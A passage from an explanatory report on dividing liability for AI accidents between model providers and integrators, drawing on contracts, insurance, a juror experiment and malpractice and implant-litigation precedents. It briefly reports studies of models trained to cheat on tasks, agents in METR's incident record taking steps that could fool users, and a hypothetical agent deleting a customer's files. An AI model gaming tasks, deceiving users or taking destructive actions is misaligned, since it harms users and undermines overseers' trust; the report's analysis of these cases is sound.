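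Both studies deliberately trained models to cheat, which few integrators would do, so they cannot show how often ordinary training causes harm. But their results do make responsibility harder to divide. An integrator that gave GPT-OSS this training could have prevented most of the exploits by choosing Qwen instead, and perhaps also by choosing better training data. It would be wrong to attribute a fixed share of the exploits to the model and the rest to the training.

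### What agent builders disclose

Outsiders can compare models on public benchmarks, but they have much less information about the products built on those models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries about safety, and it found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents.

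Information was missing for 198 of the 1,350 entries in the AI Agent Index, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Most of the gaps are in two of the index's six categories, "Safety" and "Ecosystem Interaction". The missing share works out to 56% of the safety entries and about 6% of all the others combined. According to the index's website, 25 of the 30 agents have no disclosed internal safety results and 23 have no information about testing by outsiders.

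Leon Staufer, the lead author, told the university that many developers concentrate on the safety of the underlying model. He argued that an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies also produce safety-critical behaviour. An integrator that publishes nothing may still have tested its agent thoroughly, but a court that relied on public documents would learn much more about the provider's safety work than about the integrator's, whichever mattered more in the accident.

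### Evidence in someone else's hands

A court can order companies to hand over private records, but the records may not exist, or the company that has to explain a decision may not hold them. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the full prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the settings that shaped the result. Providers also update their models, so a system may behave differently months after passing its tests.

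The hosting company might have a log showing that the agent received a request to fix a website and deleted 4,000 files. Without the prompt and the model version, nobody could tell whether the company's instructions encouraged the deletion or a recent update made the model less cautious. The EU directive's presumption against defendants that withhold evidence would not reveal the cause if nobody had recorded those details.

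Better records would let an expert repeat the task and change one thing at a time. In an invented example, the original agent deletes the shop's data in 40 of 100 repetitions. It never does so when the hosting company adds an approval step, and it does so four times when the provider supplies a more cautious model. The hosting company could therefore have prevented all 40 losses and the provider 36 of them. These figures are useful for judging each company's precautions, but they add up to more than the total harm because either precaution would have prevented most of the losses, so the court would still need a rule for dividing liability.

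Such a test requires the provider to keep old model versions available and the integrator to record its prompts, settings, permissions and approvals. It also depends on agents leaving accurate records. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is reassuring on this point because in none of its incidents did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, although in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

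Investigators cannot tell from accident logs which tests the provider considered but never ran. To make that possible, the provider would have to record its safety decisions before release, including why it stopped testing. A law could encourage this by presuming carelessness when such records are missing, although the paperwork would burden a small integrator more than a large provider.

### How jurors assign fault

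In American courts, a jury may have to use this evidence to divide liability by percentage. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment in which 199 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, acted as jurors online. Each judged two of four scenarios, which included the diet plan and the deleted data. In another, a scammer faked a kidnapping by playing a cloned voice to the victim's husband. In the fourth, an AI system leaked a novel by reproducing it after an editor had uploaded it.

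In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the AI system's user, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third, participants learned a pair of legal rules, such as joint and several liability with a deduction for the victim's own fault, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

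In the first phase, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one scenario. They blamed it much more often for the leaked novel and the deleted data, where the deployer had contributed to the harm, than in the other two scenarios. When participants could no longer blame the system, they often did not shift all of its share to the deployer.

One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. If the deployer had taken over the system's share, its own would have risen to 55%. The participant instead chose 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user, which spreads the system's 15% in proportion to the original shares. Among cases where people had blamed the AI system, blame moved to the victim or user in 73% if any noticeable rise in their share counts, and in 27% if only a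 rise beyond the proportional one counts. On either measure, blaming the AI system can reduce what a company pays.

The participants were better at ranking the parties by fault than at choosing each party's percentage. They had answered questions about whether each party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When their answers put one party above another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. But when their answers about two parties were identical, the two shares were within ten percentage points only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random.

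This gives some support to a law that fixes the percentages and has jurors decide which company had the greater duty and ability to prevent the harm. But the 84% measures jurors' agreement with their own earlier answers, so it does not show how often they would choose the right company. They would need to do so 72% of the time for a fixed 68/32 split to beat an equal one.

Learning the legal rules changed few verdicts. Where a rule made compensation depend on a threshold of fault, 3.9% of verdicts crossed that threshold, compared with 2.3% among participants who had not learned the rule. Jurors therefore seem unlikely to invent fault just to make a company with money pay, which is partly why Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for careless deployers and users.

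The experiment treats the model's developer and its deployer as one company, so it does not test how jurors would divide fault between a provider and an integrator. The researchers leave that division mainly to contract law, because two corporations are well placed to negotiate it before an accident or settle it afterwards.

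## Do contracts and insurance undo the legal allocation?

A provider and an integrator can use a contract to reallocate the liability that a court or legislature assigns them. Suppose a new law moves €40,000 a year of expected liability from the travel agency to its model provider. If the provider raises its yearly fee by €40,000, neither company is better or worse off than before. If each could also check the other's work, they would agree to take both of the €60,000 precautions whichever of them was liable, because spending €120,000 would avoid €200,000 in damages. Economists usually trace this argument to Ronald Coase. If it holds for AI products, the law's choice of defendant changes only prices.

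The argument applies only to how the two companies divide liability. The total they owe still depends on the law, because neither has much reason to bargain on behalf of the people their product might harm.

### Safety work when only integrators pay

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market with one provider and several competing integrators, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give wrong advice about cancelling a booking. In the main version, only the agencies pay for accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation. The companies act in this order:

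1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, in competition with one another.

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples a company collects for it. If the provider collects n examples and an agency collects k, the agency's chatbot has a safety level of k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general examples help an agency less than its own do. Safety is the sum of the two companies' contributions, so neither company is pivotal.

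Accidents cost less as the safety level rises, but each further example helps less than the one before. Every agency therefore has a level, k_m, beyond which another example is not worth its price. The agency makes up the difference between this level and what the provider has supplied:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Suppose k_m is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider collects 2,500 examples, they count for 50, and each agency adds 50 of its own. If the provider collects 6,400, they count for 80, and each agency adds only 20, so the chatbots are no safer. The provider makes them safer only if it collects more than 10,000 examples, and by then the agencies add none.

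Competition pushes the agencies above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from rivals, whose losses the agency ignores. For example, suppose ten agencies sell holidays that are partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety level halves the cost of accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, k_m is then twice the level that would be best for industry profit. With two agencies, it is about 15% above that level.

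This doesn't mean that the chatbots are too safe, because industry profit leaves out harm that no company pays for. Adding competitors can also make the chatbots less safe, since each agency then sells less and has a lower k_m.

The provider tends to do too little because it pays for safety training before negotiating fees, and each agency then pays it only part of what that agency gains from a safer model. With equal bargaining power, a flat subscription fee and ρ at 0.5, the provider collects a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry. If the ten agencies pay by use instead, it collects about a sixth. The agencies would all gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone. The chatbots are no less safe as long as the agencies make up the difference themselves, but then all ten pay for work that the provider could have done once.

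A legal safety minimum that applies only to integrators never reduces safety in this model, but it can in the model of Laufer and colleagues. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

### What changes when the provider becomes liable

In an appendix, Tsoy also makes the provider liable. If the law moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, all the companies do as much safety work as before and earn the same profits. Only the fee changes, because the provider charges more to cover its new costs.

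Liability that neither company owed before makes accidents more expensive for the companies, so they save more by preventing them. But it also raises the cost of every sale, partly through accidents that no amount of training would prevent. The companies then sell less, so they gain less from making the product safer. If new liability raises the avoidable accident costs per sale by 20%, k_m rises by about 4% if sales fall by 10%, but drops by about 2% if sales fall by 20%. New liability is therefore most useful where safety work can prevent most of the accidents.

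The finding that a different split changes only the fee depends on Tsoy changing the order of events. A liable provider wants each agency to do at least some safety work, so in the appendix the two companies bargain over k and the fee together. They choose the k that is best for them jointly. An accident costs them the same total whichever one pays, so the split doesn't affect their choice of k.

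They can do this only if the provider can verify k. Suppose it can't, and each agency chooses k alone after agreeing the fee, as in the main version. If the law moves half the accident costs to the provider, each example saves the agency only half as much. With the same figures as before, k_m falls from 100 to 71. An agency whose provider has supplied the equivalent of 50 cuts its own contribution from 50 to 21. A different fee would not prevent this, because the agency pays the same rate however much safety training it does.

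The agencies also need to know how much safety training the provider has done. In the model, they know this before they negotiate, so a provider with no liability still invests in safety to earn a higher fee. If the agencies could not tell a safer AI model from a riskier one, that reward would disappear, and liability would be the provider's main reason to invest. Under double moral hazard, then, the legal split of liability affects safety as well as prices.

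The model also leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy considers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, so the result does not apply to losses too large for either company to pay.

### What providers' contracts say

Providers' standard contracts shift a lot of liability between provider and integrator but specify little of the safety work of either. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, which OpenAI has since updated. The customer in these contracts is the integrator.

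| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General cap on what either company owes the other | the customer's fees for the previous 12 months | the customer's payments for the previous 12 months |
| Claims the provider covers for the customer | intellectual property | intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers for the provider | those related to its inputs and data, or to use that breaks the provider's rules | those related to its application or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
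| Does the cap limit this cover? | no | no |
| Who must judge whether an output is suitable | the customer | the customer |

The cap applies to both companies, but not to their *indemnities*, which are promises to cover each other's liability to outsiders. The integrator promises much more than the provider does. Suppose a customer of the pharmacy takes a recalled medicine and wins €1 million in damages, of which the court assigns €400,000 to the provider. Under OpenAI's wording, the pharmacy would have to cover that €400,000 too, because the claim is related to its application.

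Anthropic's wording is narrower. It would probably cover a claim about a recall missing from the pharmacy's list, because the pharmacy supplied the list. If the model misread a complete list, lawyers could argue over whether the claim was "related to" the pharmacy's data.

The cap matters if the victim collects the whole €1 million from the pharmacy and the pharmacy then tries to recover part of it from the provider. If the pharmacy pays €12,000 a year for the model, it can recover at most that amount, or 1.2% of the loss. Anthropic's cap expressly covers claims for negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence.

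Where courts enforce such terms, the provider may bear almost none of the loss, whatever its legal share. In the accident model, this prevents almost no accidents if the provider is pivotal, and is clearly worse than the best split if the pharmacy is pivotal. But an indemnity protects the provider only as far as the integrator can pay, so a provider whose customer is bankrupt still bears the share the law assigns to it.

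Providers do accept uncapped liability for one kind of harm. Both companies cover claims that their models' outputs infringe intellectual property, and Google Cloud has extended its own indemnity to such claims. This makes economic sense because the provider chooses the training data and customers cannot inspect it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the protection if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A provider can often tell from its own servers whether a customer has switched off a filter, so the contract rewards care that the provider can check. Neither company's standard terms offer a similar indemnity for wrong advice or deleted data.

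The contracts also require some safety work from the integrator. Anthropic's customers must evaluate whether outputs suit their purpose, including whether a person should review them, and must warn users to check factual statements independently. For agents, OpenAI requires "oversight appropriate to the task", including clear instructions, suitable limits and a review of what the agent does. But unlike the bargain over k in Tsoy's appendix, the word "appropriate" does not set an amount of work, and the provider can rarely see whether anyone does the reviews.

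The provider promises less about its own work. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, and customers can request an independent auditor's report on its security once a year. Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are accurate. Neither contract commits the provider to any particular amount of testing for false or harmful answers.

The standard terms are weak evidence that leaving nearly all the loss with the integrator is best for safety. The argument for trusting them is that companies know their business better than a court does, so the split they agree on is probably the best one. In the accident model, two solvent companies that had to pay for all the harm would choose the 68/32 split themselves and settle the difference in cash. However, many integrators accept published terms without negotiating, and they pay the same published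 rates however careful they are. A provider that offered to cover part of every integrator's losses might also attract the careless ones first, which would give it a reason to refuse even if sharing losses made most products safer.

### Colorado's limit on indemnities

Colorado's new law will void indemnities that would let companies escape its rule on relative fault. Suppose a court finds the maker of a hiring tool 70% at fault for discrimination and the employer 30%. Without this provision, an employer that had promised to indemnify the maker would also pay the maker's share, and the maker would have no financial reason to avoid the same fault in future.

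The Colorado General Assembly gave no reason in the text beyond calling such terms "contrary to public policy". There is an economic reason to ban them while still letting the maker raise its price. The maker receives the higher price whether or not it tests the tool, so if testing reduces the damages it owes, it keeps the saving. Under a full indemnity, the maker still bears the cost of testing, but the employer gets the saving.

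The ban applies to indemnities given by either party. The law firm Ogletree Deakins warns that it exposes employers that signed contracts expecting the developer to absorb liability for discrimination. The firm expects many mutual indemnities in business contracts for AI to become partly unenforceable in Colorado. The ban also covers terms that have the effect of an indemnity, which might include some liability caps. No court has yet applied the ban.

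A developer can keep its indemnity if it supplied the documentation that the law requires and the deployer used the system in a way that the developer never intended, advertised or agreed to. This gives developers a reason to tell deployers about their systems' known limits. Other commercial terms remain valid, and companies can still buy insurance. The ban covers only discrimination, so the pharmacy's indemnity in the recalled medicine example would stand.

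Extending such a ban to all AI accidents would prevent companies from using contracts to correct a court's mistake. If a court misidentified the pivotal party, the two companies could otherwise agree to move most of the loss to the party that is actually pivotal. A law could instead let companies move part of the loss between them but require each to keep a minimum share. That would rule out the worst splits without requiring the court to find the best one.

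### What an insurer can add

Liability insurance can weaken a company's incentive to take care, as an indemnity can, because someone else pays for the accident. Suppose the travel agency buys full cover at a fixed premium. Having staff review the chatbot's answers would still cost €60,000 and prevent €100,000 of expected harm, but it would save the agency nothing.

An insurer can restore the agency's incentive to review answers if it can check that the review is done. If the agency bears 20% of each loss, the review saves it €20,000, which is less than the review costs. If the insurer also takes €50,000 off the premium for agencies that prove they review answers, the total saving is €70,000, and the review becomes worth paying for. The insurer gains too, because the review cuts its expected payments by €80,000, which is more than the discount.

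*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance has a "net regulatory effect", meaning that insurers' measures reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Besides using deductibles and risk-based premiums, insurers can monitor customers, refuse cover to companies that lack certain safeguards, and reject claims from those that broke the policy's terms. Some also pay for safety research.

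Whether insurance makes a company more or less careful depends partly on how careful it was before, and why. If it already took the right amount of care, insurance could only weaken its incentive. If it was careless because it could not pay for a large accident, or because its managers were overconfident, an insurer that had to pay the claims might make it more careful. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, also reports sceptics' evidence that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes or hide information instead of reducing risk.

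An insurer may be better able than an integrator to judge a provider. The pharmacy sees only one chatbot, but an insurer that covers 500 integrators could compare their claims and find that products built on one model cause twice as many accidents as those built on another. If the insurer charged more to cover products built on the riskier model, that model's provider would lose customers unless it improved the model. The comparison would work only if integrators recorded which model version they used and the insurer allowed for differences between their products.

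This advantage also helps explain why a law might ban indemnities but allow insurance. An integrator that indemnifies its provider is in effect insuring a company whose testing it cannot inspect. An insurer can demand test results before offering cover and charge more if they are poor. If it doesn't ask for results and charges everyone the same premium, its policy weakens incentives as much as the indemnity would.

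Trout finds that insurers can do less to improve safety where accidents are small or harm a company's own customers, as with the travel agency's false refund promises, because market pressure already encourages care there. Trout thinks insurers can do the most about catastrophes that harm outsiders, but insurance policies typically exclude such risks. An exclusion leaves the loss with the company, which gives a solvent company more reason to be careful but means victims collect less if the company can't pay.

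Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement that developers of the most advanced AI insure against catastrophes. A single specialised insurer would cover the few largest developers, ideally as a *mutual*, which its policyholders own. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to insist that the others take care. The law would bar developers from meeting the requirement through a *pure captive*, an insurer owned by the one company it covers, because the developer would still bear the risk itself.

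Trout also finds that this kind of insurance works best if the law channels liability to one party, whether or not that party was at fault. The insurer would then know exactly whom to inspect. But if only developers were liable, integrators would lose their own reason to prevent a catastrophe. The insurer would have to influence integrators through the developer, for instance by refusing to cover a developer unless it cut off customers that removed its safeguards.

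## What happened when other fields moved liability from one party to another

If contracts and insurance fully undid the legal split of liability, changing the law would not affect accidents. Nobody has tested this for AI companies, and Colorado's rule on relative fault is not yet in force. The nearest evidence comes from American hospitals, where many states made it harder to collect the whole loss from one rich defendant, and from medical implants, where lawsuits against suppliers led Congress to protect them.

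### Hospitals, doctors and births

Suppose a baby is injured during birth, and a court awards the family $1 million. It finds the doctor 70% at fault and the hospital, whose nurse also made a mistake, 30%. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect everything from the hospital. Under a typical reform, a defendant owes the whole sum only if it bears at least half the fault. The hospital would then owe $300,000, and the family would have to pursue the doctor for the rest.

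Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, model the doctor's expected liability as

λ × (expected cost of the doctor's errors) + (1 − λ) × (expected cost of the hospital's errors)

where λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.6, avoiding an error that would have cost $100,000 saves the doctor only $60,000. Reform raises λ, so the doctor gains more from being careful. Nobody can measure λ directly, but the model predicts that errors should fall after a reform.

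Currie and MacLeod tested this with records of about 2.4 million births between 1989 and 2001, from states that had changed at least one of four liability laws. They compared how births changed in states that had just changed a law with how they changed elsewhere over the same period, adjusting for differences between mothers and counties and for each state's own trend.

After states limited joint and several liability, complications that a doctor might have prevented, such as excessive bleeding, fell by 3.5 percentage points, or 13%. Complications that doctors can rarely prevent, such as a breech position, did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that doctors took more care. Caesarean sections fell by 1.7 percentage points from an average of about 22%. Doctors earned roughly twice as much for a Caesarean as for a normal delivery, and in the study's model, doctors who risk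 less from errors perform more Caesareans. Newborns' health scores did not change.

Another test looked at Illinois and Ohio, where courts struck down the reforms. Once a court strikes down a law, the old rule also applies to earlier mistakes that are still in dispute, so a doctor who expected such a ruling had less reason to be careful even before it came. Preventable complications rose by about 2.5 points in the year before these reforms ended, although this result comes from only two states.

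Only seven states changed this rule during the period. The fall in Caesareans disappears without the adjustment for state trends, and it is not statistically significant when each law is tested separately. The fall in preventable complications remains in both cases. A study by Iizuka of hospital records from 1994 to 2007, described in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, also found fewer preventable complications after this reform.

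Insurance did not cancel the effect, even though insurers pay almost all claims against doctors and don't base premiums on a doctor's own record. A claim can still take up a doctor's time, cause distress and damage their reputation. Hospitals can search a national database that lists every malpractice payment made on a doctor's behalf.

### Fatal accidents

In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009) studied accidental deaths across the United States from 1981 to 2004. They left out car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. Most of the remaining deaths came from falls, drownings, suffocation and fires.

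After a state limited joint and several liability, the death rate from these accidents fell by about 3%. The same reform in every state would prevent an estimated 1,400 to 1,700 deaths a year. The reduction grew from about 2% in a reform's first two years to almost 5% after more than five years. Deaths outside hospitals also fell, so better treatment of the injured probably does not explain the result. The reductions were concentrated among young children and people aged 65 or over, which suggests that landlords, for example, became more careful but employers did not.

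In theory, this reform could have increased deaths, because it gave rich defendants less reason to take care and poorer ones more. If rich organisations were much better at preventing accidents, their reduced care would have outweighed the others' extra care. The fall in deaths suggests that the poorer parties' extra care mattered more.

Carvell and colleagues suggest that people who cannot pay damages may become more careful because a rich defendant can now save money by proving that someone else was at fault. The defendant therefore has a reason to bring them into the case, and a court case takes up their time and causes them trouble even if they have no money. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not observe it happening.

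Reducing liability for all defendants increased accidental deaths. They rose by about 4.5% when some states began deducting a victim's insurance payouts from damages. The benefit of limiting joint and several liability therefore seems to come from changing who pays rather than from reducing the total paid.

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), however, found no significant effect of the joint liability reform on non-traffic accidental deaths. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their own decision to separate out overdoses, and partly to their adjustment for state trends. Both decisions are reasonable, but the result would be more secure if it did not depend on them.

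*State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment* found that older patients with a torn shoulder tendon were 5 percentage points more likely to have surgery in states with "JSL rules (lower liability)". If that phrase refers to states that had limited joint and several liability, the result is the opposite of the fall in Caesareans. However, the study compares different states rather than the same states before and after a reform, and more surgery does not necessarily mean less careful surgery.

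### From doctors to integrators

The studies of births and deaths support putting more liability on the party closest to the harm, which for AI is usually the integrator, and are evidence against making a rich provider pay for an integrator's mistakes. They also fit the view that liability should fall on the pivotal party, since a doctor's work during a difficult birth is hard to replace. But neither study recorded whose work was indispensable, so they cannot show which view is right. The reforms also assigned liability by fault, as Colorado's law will, and a hospital that was mostly at fault could still owe the full damages.

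A doctor has a personal reputation and years of training to lose, whereas the owners of a failed chatbot company can start another one. So a public record of settlements might make integrators more careful, but only if it also named the owners.

A provider's safety work protects more people than a hospital's, so if a provider tested less, integrators' extra care might not make up for it.

According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour joint and several liability where one party can monitor and control the others, as a main contractor can with subcontractors. They may prefer proportionate liability where the parties act independently. A provider that runs its model on its own servers has some of a main contractor's control, while the developer of an open-weight model has almost none once others have downloaded it.

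The two studies also do not measure how much victims collected. A lawmaker who adopted proportionate liability for AI would have to weigh any gain in safety against the losses of victims whose defendants could not pay.

### Lawsuits against implant suppliers

The jaw implant case is an example of a supplier facing lawsuits over products that other companies designed. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons then found that the implants were breaking apart and damaging bone, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a plastic for the implants.

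*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits, involving 1,605 patients and their spouses, over jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of its material. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. It had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from selling the material for jaw implants.

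DuPont and other large suppliers stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer could honour them. The component-parts doctrine already protected suppliers of sound materials from liability, but they still had to pay to defend themselves in court.

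Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures had led to the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting for the remaining implants fell 36% relative to patenting for other devices. Applications to sell new high-risk implants also fell relative to applications for other high-risk devices.

The number of implant operations did not fall significantly compared with other procedures, so patients' fear of implants probably does not explain the drop in patenting. American companies also reduced their patenting more than foreign companies, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. Both findings suggest that the loss of suppliers was an important cause. The suppliers did not patent fewer polymers, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

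The decline affected the most cited patents as well as the least cited, so the lawsuits stopped important inventions as well as minor ones. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but this rough estimate does not fully account for injuries the devices might have caused. Because their study measures innovation, it cannot show whether patients became safer.

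Liability does not always discourage innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, in which companies that spent more on liability insurance generally spent more on research. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over medical devices led to fewer new products in the same device category, but not in other categories. By contrast, the lawsuits over jaw and breast implants also affected unrelated implants, because all of these implants relied on the same suppliers. Lawsuits over one AI product could similarly affect others that share its provider.

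### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

The U.S. Congress responded in August 1998 with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*. Under the Act, a supplier is generally liable to a patient only if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material failed to meet the contract or agreed specifications. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss the case early, before it has to hand over much evidence. The Act excludes claims about silicone gel breast implants.

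A careless supplier can still be held liable. Within 90 days of a final judgment against the manufacturer, either the manufacturer or the patient can ask the court to bring the supplier back into the case. The court may do so if it finds that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing helped cause the harm. It must also find either that the manufacturer should therefore pay less or, if the patient made the request, that the patient is unlikely to recover full damages from the other defendants.

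American implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices about four or five years after the Act. This recovery is weaker evidence than the original decline, because implant makers had also been looking for new suppliers and offering existing ones better indemnities and insurance. Patenting might have recovered without the Act.

### From polymers to AI models

The implant case favours integrator liability, particularly the component-parts doctrine. Galasso and Luo expect similar problems where a large supplier serves many industries, its customers are small and likely to go bankrupt, and harms are hard to predict, and they mention AI as a field where this could happen. For example, if the pharmacy pays its provider €12,000 a year but exposes it to €20,000 of expected liability and legal costs, the provider will raise the price or stop supplying the pharmacy. The recall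 chatbot might then disappear even if it prevented more harm than it caused.

DuPont is an imperfect comparison for an AI provider in one important respect. It could do very little to make a jaw implant safer, because it supplied only one input and did not design the implant. An AI provider decides how its model behaves when the model lacks information or receives a dangerous request, so holding the provider liable could prevent accidents that holding DuPont liable could not. A provider may also be able to charge more for risky uses instead of abandoning them.

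Copying the 1998 Act for AI would give providers too much protection, because the Act holds a supplier to its specifications and AI providers promise little about the accuracy of their models. The Act's procedure for bringing a careless supplier back into the case would be more useful. A court could first decide the case against the integrator, then bring in the provider if the provider's negligence had contributed to the harm and the victim remained unpaid. A careful provider would not have to pay for a bankrupt integrator, as it would under Hay and Spier's residual rule. The provider would have to preserve the model version and its test records from the start of the case.

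The size of the jurisdiction that adopts the rule may matter too. Helland and colleagues (2018), as described by Galasso and Luo, studied state laws that moved liability from doctors towards drug companies. They argue that if a drug company has to charge the same price everywhere, making it more liable in one small state can increase sales of a harmful drug there. The price hardly changes, while local doctors have less to fear from prescribing the drug. An AI provider that charges the same price worldwide might react just as little to one small state's law, while integrators in that state became less careful. The same rule would have a better chance of changing the provider's behaviour if it applied across the United States or the European Union.
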